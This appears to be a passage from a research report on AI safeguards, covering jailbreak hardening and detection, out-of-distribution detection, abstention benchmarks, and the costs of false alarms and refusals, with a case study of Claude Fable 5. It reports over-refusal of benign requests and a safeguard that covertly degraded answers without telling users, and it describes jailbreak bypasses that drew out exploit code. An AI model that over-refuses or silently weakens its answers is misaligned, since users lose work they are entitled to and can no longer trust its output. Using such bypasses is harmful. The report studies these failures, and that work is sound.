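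The jump from 59% to 91.5% is evidence that hardening can still improve a great deal, though OpenAI measured it on its own set of attacks. The 59% is also notable because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, and OpenAI had recently strengthened the classifiers around it. The two tests used different attacks, but together the results suggest that the classifiers provided much of the protection.

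Fast updates make each jailbreak less useful to attackers, and developers already block widely shared prompts. Timm and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of public jailbreaks instead of copying them, and the same tricks still worked against Grok and Gemini. An update has a lasting benefit only if it blocks the underlying trick as well as the wording.

None of these measures works once people can download a model, because the developer cannot close accounts, hide scores or fix weaknesses in copies others already have. Davies estimates that open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

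### A fair contest

A direct test would start with one language model and produce three versions: one with a detector, one hardened and one with both. The teams building them would get equal computing budgets, and each version would have to complete the same share of harmless tasks, so that none could win by refusing more. The organisers would assign skilled attackers to the versions at random and pay them for success. Half the attackers would get the model's weights, any detector scores and unlimited tries. The others would get ordinary accounts, which the operator would close after repeated alarms.

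The main result would be the number of hours before an attacker found a method that worked on most of the forbidden tasks. The organisers would then show each team the successful attacks, allow a week for repairs and run the contest again with new attackers, because quick repair is one of the main arguments for detectors. If the hardened version lasted longer against attackers with full access, and the detector lasted longer against those with ordinary accounts, developers who release their weights should focus on hardening and those who run their own models should focus on detection. If the version with both defences lasted no longer than the better of the other two, developers would have little reason to build both.

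## Do models notice unfamiliar inputs when nobody is attacking?

Detection should work best when nobody is attacking, because unfamiliar inputs such as films from a new scanner do not change in response to a detector. Image detectors catch most pictures that look nothing like the training data, but they miss most that differ only slightly. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a question lacks necessary information, then answer it anyway.

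### Three scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the highest class probability. If a network gives its K classes the raw scores f₁ to f_K, this is

highest probability = max over k of exp(f_k) ÷ [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Another score, called energy, uses the size of the raw scores as well as the gaps between them:

energy = −log [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

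Here a high value is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This table gives invented raw scores for a network that classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia, collapsed lung or healthy.

| Film | Raw scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear chest film | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | −6.0 |
| Blurred chest film | 3, 2.8, 2.5 | 41% | −3.9 |
| Knee | 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | −2.0 |

Each of the knee film's raw scores is 4 lower than the clear chest film's, so the gaps between scores are the same, and so the highest probability is too. A detector that rejects films whose highest probability is below 90% would reject the blurred chest film and accept the knee. One that rejects films with energy above −3 would reject only the knee. Energy works here because the knee has low raw scores, but ordinary training does not ensure that unfamiliar images get low raw scores.

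The third score measures distance in feature space. Before a network scores the classes, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, z, called features. The builder calculates the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for that variation:

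distance = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is (5, 1). A film at (8, 1) scores 3² ÷ 4 = 2.25, while a film at (5, 3) scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16. The second film is closer to the average in ordinary distance but scores higher because it differs in a feature that hardly varies among familiar films. This score is called the squared Mahalanobis distance.

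### Very different and slightly different images

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar input a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors on photographs, medical images and factory images. The photograph tests use OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with a network trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors, including PRISM, which the researchers designed.

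| Detector | Similar categories (SSB-Hard) | Other new objects (NINCO) | Textures | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 68% | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Energy | 54% | 55% | 49% | 16% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70% | 83% | 94% | 99.8% |
| PRISM | 69% | 83% | 98% | 99.6% |

With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, PRISM missed none of the digits and 9% of the textures, but 70% of the new objects in NINCO and 83% of the images in SSB-Hard. Energy did much worse than guessing on the digits because this network's raw scores made the digits look more familiar than real photographs.

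Some of the misses come from flaws in the test. Krumpl and colleagues found an SSB-Hard image labeled "black olives" that shows an ordinary pizza, and "pizza" is an ImageNet category. NINCO's images were chosen to reduce such overlaps, so its 70% is better evidence of a real weakness.

A detector that works on one kind of image may fail on another. On video of keyhole surgery, using the model's highest probability as the detector gave an AUROC of 40%, where 50% is chance. Another detector uses sample unfamiliar images to decide how much weight to give each layer of the network. It averaged 98% on medical images but 54% on ImageNet. The useful evidence is often in the early layers for medical images and in later layers for photographs.

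PRISM therefore combines features from early and late layers. It finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, calculates the Mahalanobis distance along them, and multiplies the result by the squared size of what those directions leave out. It averaged 94% across all tests, compared with 89% for the next best detector, and added less than 1% to the running time for batches of 16 or more images.

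Detectors built on larger, more broadly trained networks also have trouble with inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and reports an AUROC of 97% on textures and 84% on NINCO. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three sizes of one pretrained network and finds that the larger ones are better at telling apart two similar collections of small photographs.

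### When detection is learnable

A detector usually has to learn from familiar inputs alone, since the builder does not know what else will arrive. In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) gives a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable and proves that detection is impossible in several settings that fail it. The paper adds that some of the assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice.

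The clearest obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar sources, because no detector can always correctly classify a film that could come from either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that ruling out overlap is not enough to guarantee that a detector can be learned, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of training films fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar, and the learner has no unfamiliar films to help it choose among them.

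A learner can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if a gap of known size separates them from familiar ones. Suppose one measurement describes each film, and no unfamiliar film lies within 0.5 of a familiar one. The learner accepts a film if it is within 0.5 of some training film and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar film, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

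Covering the range of familiar films can take an enormous number of training films. If each familiar film has one measurement between 0 and 10, one training film in each of 20 equal intervals is enough. With ten measurements, dividing each range the same way gives about 10 trillion cells, each of which needs a film. Real images have many thousands of pixel values, so practical detectors measure distance between a network's features instead. This works only if the features preserve the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images.

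### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the features often lose those differences. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out photographs of dogs. Its AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features for the two overlapped.

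To measure how much information the features contained, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors did worse, largely because they could not identify the relevant features. The most useful features also differed from one set of unfamiliar images to another.

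Scores based on class probabilities have a different problem, because they measure the network's uncertainty about which label to choose. A familiar photograph of a dog and a bicycle may have two plausible labels, which makes the network uncertain. Li and colleagues found that such scores separated familiar photographs with several labels from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. On images of striped patterns, the scores did no better than guessing because the network was as confident about them as about familiar photographs.

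Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar measurements are equally common and follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, so a detector based on it flags both or neither. But a measurement of 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while a measurement of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. Distinguishing these cases requires information about the unfamiliar data.

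A detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would still not show which answers were wrong. Accuracy can even rise on unfamiliar films, as the tests of X-ray classifiers on another maker's scanner showed. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it got 96% of familiar examples right. When they gave it examples from another collection, SNLI, detectors based on its uncertainty failed to flag more than 95% of them as unfamiliar. They count these as failures, but SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so accepting an example is the right decision whenever the model can answer it.

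*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test for whether a change in the inputs is likely to harm a particular model. It adapts Rejectron, the algorithm that looks for rules that agree on the training data but disagree on a new batch. Suppose a hospital has ten films from a new scanner and no diagnoses for them. It trains new classifiers to agree with its current one on the old films but disagree with it as often as possible on the new ones. It then repeats the process with unused films from the old scanner. If the new classifiers can disagree with the current one more often on the new scanner's films, the training data does less to determine the correct labels for those films, and the hospital should not assume that its classifier still works on them.

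The classifiers must prioritize agreement on the old films, so Ginsberg and colleagues give each disagreement on the ten new films a weight of 1/11. Disagreeing on all ten then counts for less than agreeing on one old film. Their test outperformed earlier methods, particularly with as few as ten inputs. But it evaluates films as a group, so a hospital can use it to decide when to check its classifier, though not to choose which patient's film to send to a radiologist.

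### Training on more kinds of data

Builders can instead train the model on a wider range of inputs so it answers more of them correctly. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both got 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP got 60% right and the standard network 25%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, CLIP got 72% right and the standard network 33%.

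CLIP's training data probably included many sketches, so part of the gain came from making sketches familiar. The gain is still useful to a builder, but it doesn't show how well the model will handle inputs missing from that data. *OODBench* (2026) tested current models that handle both images and text on 40,000 pairs of unfamiliar objects and their categories, and found that they still did notably worse on these, even when the categories were common.

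Training a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on slightly changed ones. One method, outlier exposure, adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across the labels for them. When Li and colleagues did this with a network that classifies small photographs, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. A hospital that trains its classifier to be uncertain about anything unusual could therefore make it less accurate on films from a new scanner.

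Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Li and colleagues recommend that builders decide whether the model should handle a change or report it. Broader training is usually the better choice for the new scanner. It can also help the network abstain on the knee image, but it cannot supply a correct lung diagnosis.

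### Questions that have no answer

A question to a language model can be worded in a familiar way and still have no good answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they grouped into six kinds. The example of the dog's prescription in this table comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

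| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Depends on opinion | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
| Missing facts | How much medicine should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? |
| Unclear intent | What is the population of Georgia? |

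A model could abstain by saying that it did not know, asking for the dog's weight, or pointing out the false premise. Another language model judged whether each answer abstained, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference on average. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

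Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made the models more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

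*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, with no price given for the first sixteen. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, often wrote in its reasoning that a price was missing. In more than two-fifths of cases where it identified missing information, it then made up an assumption and gave a definite answer.

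Li and Gu then trained the model on that one problem. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest. They trained the original, without the instruction, to assign next-token probabilities similar to the copy's. After ten training steps, the model handled unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science much better.

| Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Got answerable questions right | Abstained on answerable questions |
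|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

When Li and Gu trained the model on the same problem with the missing price restored, abstention did not improve. This suggests that the gain came from the missing information rather than from practice with arithmetic. Ten training steps on one problem could hardly have taught the model to recognise missing facts in graduate-level science, so it probably had much of that ability already. The choice of problem matters, however, because training on two others produced almost no gain.

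### Invented concepts

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about 62,411 concepts that do not exist. They made the concepts by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model's description of any remaining concept was therefore almost certainly invented.

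The wording of the question strongly affected whether models abstained. Together, the six models that answered questions about the full set failed to abstain in 16% of answers when asked whether a concept existed and 33% when asked what it meant. For invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newer models, failed on 6% of questions about existence and 42% of questions about meaning. Someone who doubts that a term is real is therefore more likely to get a warning than someone who assumes it is.

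Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen3 family, failures generally became less common as models grew to 14 billion weights, then more common at 32 billion. When asked what invented terms meant, the Llama model with 70 billion weights failed 51% of the time, and the one with 8 billion failed 26% of the time. Reasoning models also failed more often than most ordinary ones. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, failed less often at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one, so the amount of reasoning does not by itself explain the problem.

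Training in a specialist field gave mixed results. A medical version of Google's Gemma failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. A legal model based on Mistral failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on invented concepts, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real ones. Most models abstained less on common real concepts than on invented ones. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent skill at recognizing invented concepts was general caution.

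Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which a model abstained and found that 17% contained false information about something related. For example, one model said there was no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", then described a different incident that never happened. They also note that web search often helps a model abstain, since a search for an invented name finds nothing. It helps less with rare real concepts, for which a search may return a few results that the model misreads. Some hospitals also cannot let a model search the web.

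### Comparing models that abstain

A model that gives few wrong answers may be good at identifying its errors, or it may rarely answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, who compared trained abstention with outside confidence filters, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. Yet the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

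Comparing models at the same coverage avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues also divide the remaining errors by cause. If a model gets a share r₀ of questions wrong when it answers everything, its selective risk at coverage c after training or filtering is

r(c) = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

A is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 25 answers, 21 of which were wrong. That leaves 19 errors in 75 answers, a selective risk of 25%. If training corrects four of those errors, 15 remain and the risk is 20%.

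This division shows why TruthRL, the best of the trained methods, made fewer errors than a good filter even though the two were about equally accurate in choosing which answers to withhold. Its advantage came from A, which averaged about 5 percentage points. A filter based on the model's raw word probabilities did much worse on D, scoring only 59.5%, compared with about 84% for both TruthRL and a filter that compared the meanings of several sampled answers.

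### How training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because the usual tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose between models by their scores on such tests, and many also use right-or-wrong scoring in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give higher-scoring answers.

Suppose a model produces eight answers to a hard question. One is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". A common training method compares each answer's score with the group average, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The table shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below the average under two ways of scoring.

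| Answer | Right 1, anything else 0 | Right 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.5 |

When training scores answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. Only guesses can earn a reward, so the model learns to guess. Penalizing errors encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong.

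The penalty for wrong answers has to match how the model will be used. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 makes answering worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. A hospital would need a much heavier penalty for errors. Pan and colleagues kept these scores but strengthened the training signal for abstention when most attempts at a question failed, and weakened it when most succeeded. This improved their main measure of abstention on 17 of 31 sets of questions, a modest advance on the fixed scores.

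Incentives probably explain much of the guessing, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that one model abstained less after reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong tasks. But better scoring can only teach a model to act on signs that it doesn't know the answer, and those signs may not exist for every kind of question.

### Evidence that a model knows its limits

A convincing test would use pairs of questions that differ in one respect. One question would omit a necessary fact that its twin includes, or one would name an invented disease and its twin a real but rare one. The model would earn a point only by abstaining on the first and answering the second correctly. A model that always answered or always abstained would score zero, and one that abstained at random would average at most 25%. If a model scored 90% without a special instruction, on kinds of questions its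 developers had not used in training, general caution could not explain the result.

Developers who claim that training has made a model more aware of its limits should also compare it with the old model plus a good filter, with both answering the same share of questions. If the answers the new model withholds are no more likely to be wrong, the training has improved only its answers. For an image classifier, the equivalent evidence would be a detector that has seen neither of two scanners in advance, but flags films from the one on which the classifier does badly and accepts films from the one on which it does well.

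Researchers could directly test whether abstention depends on what a model knows by inventing 1,000 concepts and training an open model on facts about half of them. If so, the model should then answer questions about those 500 and keep abstaining on the rest. If it starts answering questions about all 1,000, its earlier abstentions probably depended on how strange the names looked.

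## What do false alarms and refusals cost?

A system that declines often enough will make few mistakes, but many people with ordinary questions will get no answer. Nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even with an accurate detector, most blocked requests are harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of harmless ones, which is about how often Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged ordinary traffic. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

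Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change the percentage of flags that are right. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise it to almost half. The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about two-thirds of the original detector's flags would be right. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, nearly all of its flags would be right.

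A single flag is therefore weak grounds for closing an account. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would set off three or four false alarms a year if false alarms were spread evenly across users. In practice, a chemist may set off dozens and a novelist none. Repeated flags are better evidence of an attack, but an operator that investigates everyone with repeated flags will also investigate many chemists whose requests are harmless.

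A detector can be worthwhile even when 98% of its flags are wrong. This one blocks 53 harmless requests for every harmful one, so it does more good than harm if answering a harmful request is more than 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, as is easily the case when the request is for help with a nerve agent.

It is harder to decide how strict the detector should be. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 99 of the 100 harmful requests but flag 5% of harmless ones. The operator would stop four more harmful requests but get about 495,000 more false alarms, or roughly 124,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

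### Hardened models over-refuse too

This problem remains if a developer trains the model to refuse instead of adding a detector. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark made to measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" The later OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and its developers found that among 32 models, the safer ones tended to over-refuse more.

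Newer models have almost solved XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models the prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other models both judged it to be one. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused in three collections of harmless prompts and in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

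| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
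| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |

These collections consist of prompts that look dangerous, so refusal rates are far higher than in ordinary use. They do show that models still over-refuse harder prompts, and that the models that refused harmful requests most often also refused many harmless ones.

The last two rows show the two designs separately. Anthropic's classifiers, which stop a request before or while the model answers, caused nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts. Someone who looked only at the total would attribute those refusals to the model.

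On prompts that nobody had adapted to either system, GPT-5 mini, a hardened model with no classifier blocks, declined almost the same share of harmful requests as Opus 5 with its classifiers, and only slightly more of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. This is only a rough comparison of hardening and detection, because the models differ in many other ways.

Asking again rarely helps. When Jordan repeated the refused harmless prompts four times, between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mix of answers and refusals. Counting disputed replies more loosely raised this to between 22% and 35%.

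Detectors have particular trouble with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the MTK detector, set eight detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts and then gave them such prompts from OR-Bench. SelfDefend flagged 55% of these and HSF flagged 32%, although four detectors flagged 6% or fewer. MTK flagged 2%, partly because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of this kind. Training the other detectors on such prompts reduced their false alarms, but often made them catch fewer attacks. SaP, for example, went from catching 73% of attacks to 41%.

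### Refusing the right things

Weidener and colleagues tested whether 19 models refuse more as the danger rises. They wrote 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set asked for the same kind of protein-design work on different targets. The benign request targeted an ordinary human protein. The "dual-use" request, which could serve either medicine or weapons, targeted a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. The borderline request fell in between. They also wrote 15 clearly harmful requests with no medical or defensive purpose. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models.

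| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Difference | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 1.3% |

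A model's refusal rate on benign requests means little by itself. Mistral Large 3 refused few benign requests, but it also answered nearly all the clearly harmful ones. Kimi K2.6 refused the most and hardly distinguished between an ordinary protein and a toxin. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests could not rise because they were already at 100%.

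Weidener and colleagues prefer to rank models by Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the refusal rate for benign ones. This is fairer than ranking by refusal rate, but it assumes that a model should refuse dual-use requests, even though these had legitimate research purposes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly because it answered most dual-use requests, yet it refused 96% of the clearly harmful requests and few benign ones. Youden's J also gives a percentage point of missed requests the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, regardless of how many people are affected or how much harm results.

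When a chatbot wrongly refuses a question, the user loses a little time. A research team can lose much more, because laboratories increasingly use language models to run a chain of design programs, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had to choose how strictly to screen requests. The model was so capable at hacking and biology that the company feared attackers would misuse it. Classifiers checked for requests in these fields, and Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

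According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably benign. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

The margin is meant to limit what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the harmful ones score above 70. If the threshold is 70, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 10 can bring a harmful request from 75 down to 65, and the classifier lets it through. If the threshold is 40, the same jailbreak works only on requests that would have scored between 40 and 50, which are probably harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks ordinary requests that score between 40 and 70.

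Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

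Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing with weaker models is a sensible test that others can repeat.

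Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

If Anthropic is right about the bypass, programmers now face more false alarms so that Fable 5 will refuse requests that weaker models answer. Anthropic had a reason to accept this, because one reported miss had led to every user losing access for 19 days. A developer that expects a miss to lead to a similar loss of access will make its detector stricter than the direct harm from a miss would justify.

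### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmless and dangerous work can look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

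Users complained about Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training examples. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting lab results, and the company consulted experts on them before retraining the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer.

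The update suggests that a developer can reduce false alarms by drawing a better boundary rather than just raising the threshold. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figures for how many the classifier misses or how well it withstands jailbreaks. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so the company did not consider it usable for professional biology research.

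### What the fallback was worth

Falling back to a weaker model does much less harm than refusing outright. Headline scores may not show this difference, because testers have to decide how to count an answer from another model.

 

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects June results from several independent testers. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in place of Fable 5. It counted those answers, and Fable 5 came first.

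Vals AI, another tester, scored the model both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. So for about 38% of the questions, Fable 5's classifiers blocked the question and Opus 4.8 then answered it correctly. The classifiers made almost no difference to Vals AI's overall index, where the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%.

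The fallback helped less on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those that switched to Opus 4.8, although the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

False alarms and refusals can cost users money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that, for Fable 5 and its successors, the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, including biology requests. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says it does so in the categories with the fewest false alarms. This makes attackers pay for each failed attempt, but it also charges biologists whose harmless questions are blocked by mistake.

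### A safeguard that users could not see

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that one of the model's safeguards was originally designed to make answers less useful without telling the user. It applied when the system detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model's 319-page system card described the safeguard in a single paragraph, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

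Attackers who see a refusal know that their attempt has failed, so they can reword it and try again. If the system quietly gives them a worse answer instead, they may not realise that it has failed. Anthropic argued that quietly giving worse answers would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms.

False alarms are much more harmful when the safeguard is hidden. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it and spend days looking for the fault elsewhere. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the developer doesn't get the information it needs to reduce them.

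AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic, objected within hours. The company apologised the day after the release and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

An operator that hides its detector's scores and always gives the same short refusal can tell attackers little without misleading anyone.

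### Answering the harmless part

A request can be partly acceptable. Someone who asks how car thieves work may need only a general description of common methods, which a chatbot can give without explaining how to steal a particular car. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much of an answer as its rules allow.

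OpenAI's earlier model o3 learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. Researchers asked it the same technical question about igniting a firework compound in two ways. It gave full details when the question sounded like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

The new method first shows the model examples of full answers, partial answers and refusals that suggest an alternative. In the next stage, one grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, and another scores it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is

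reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

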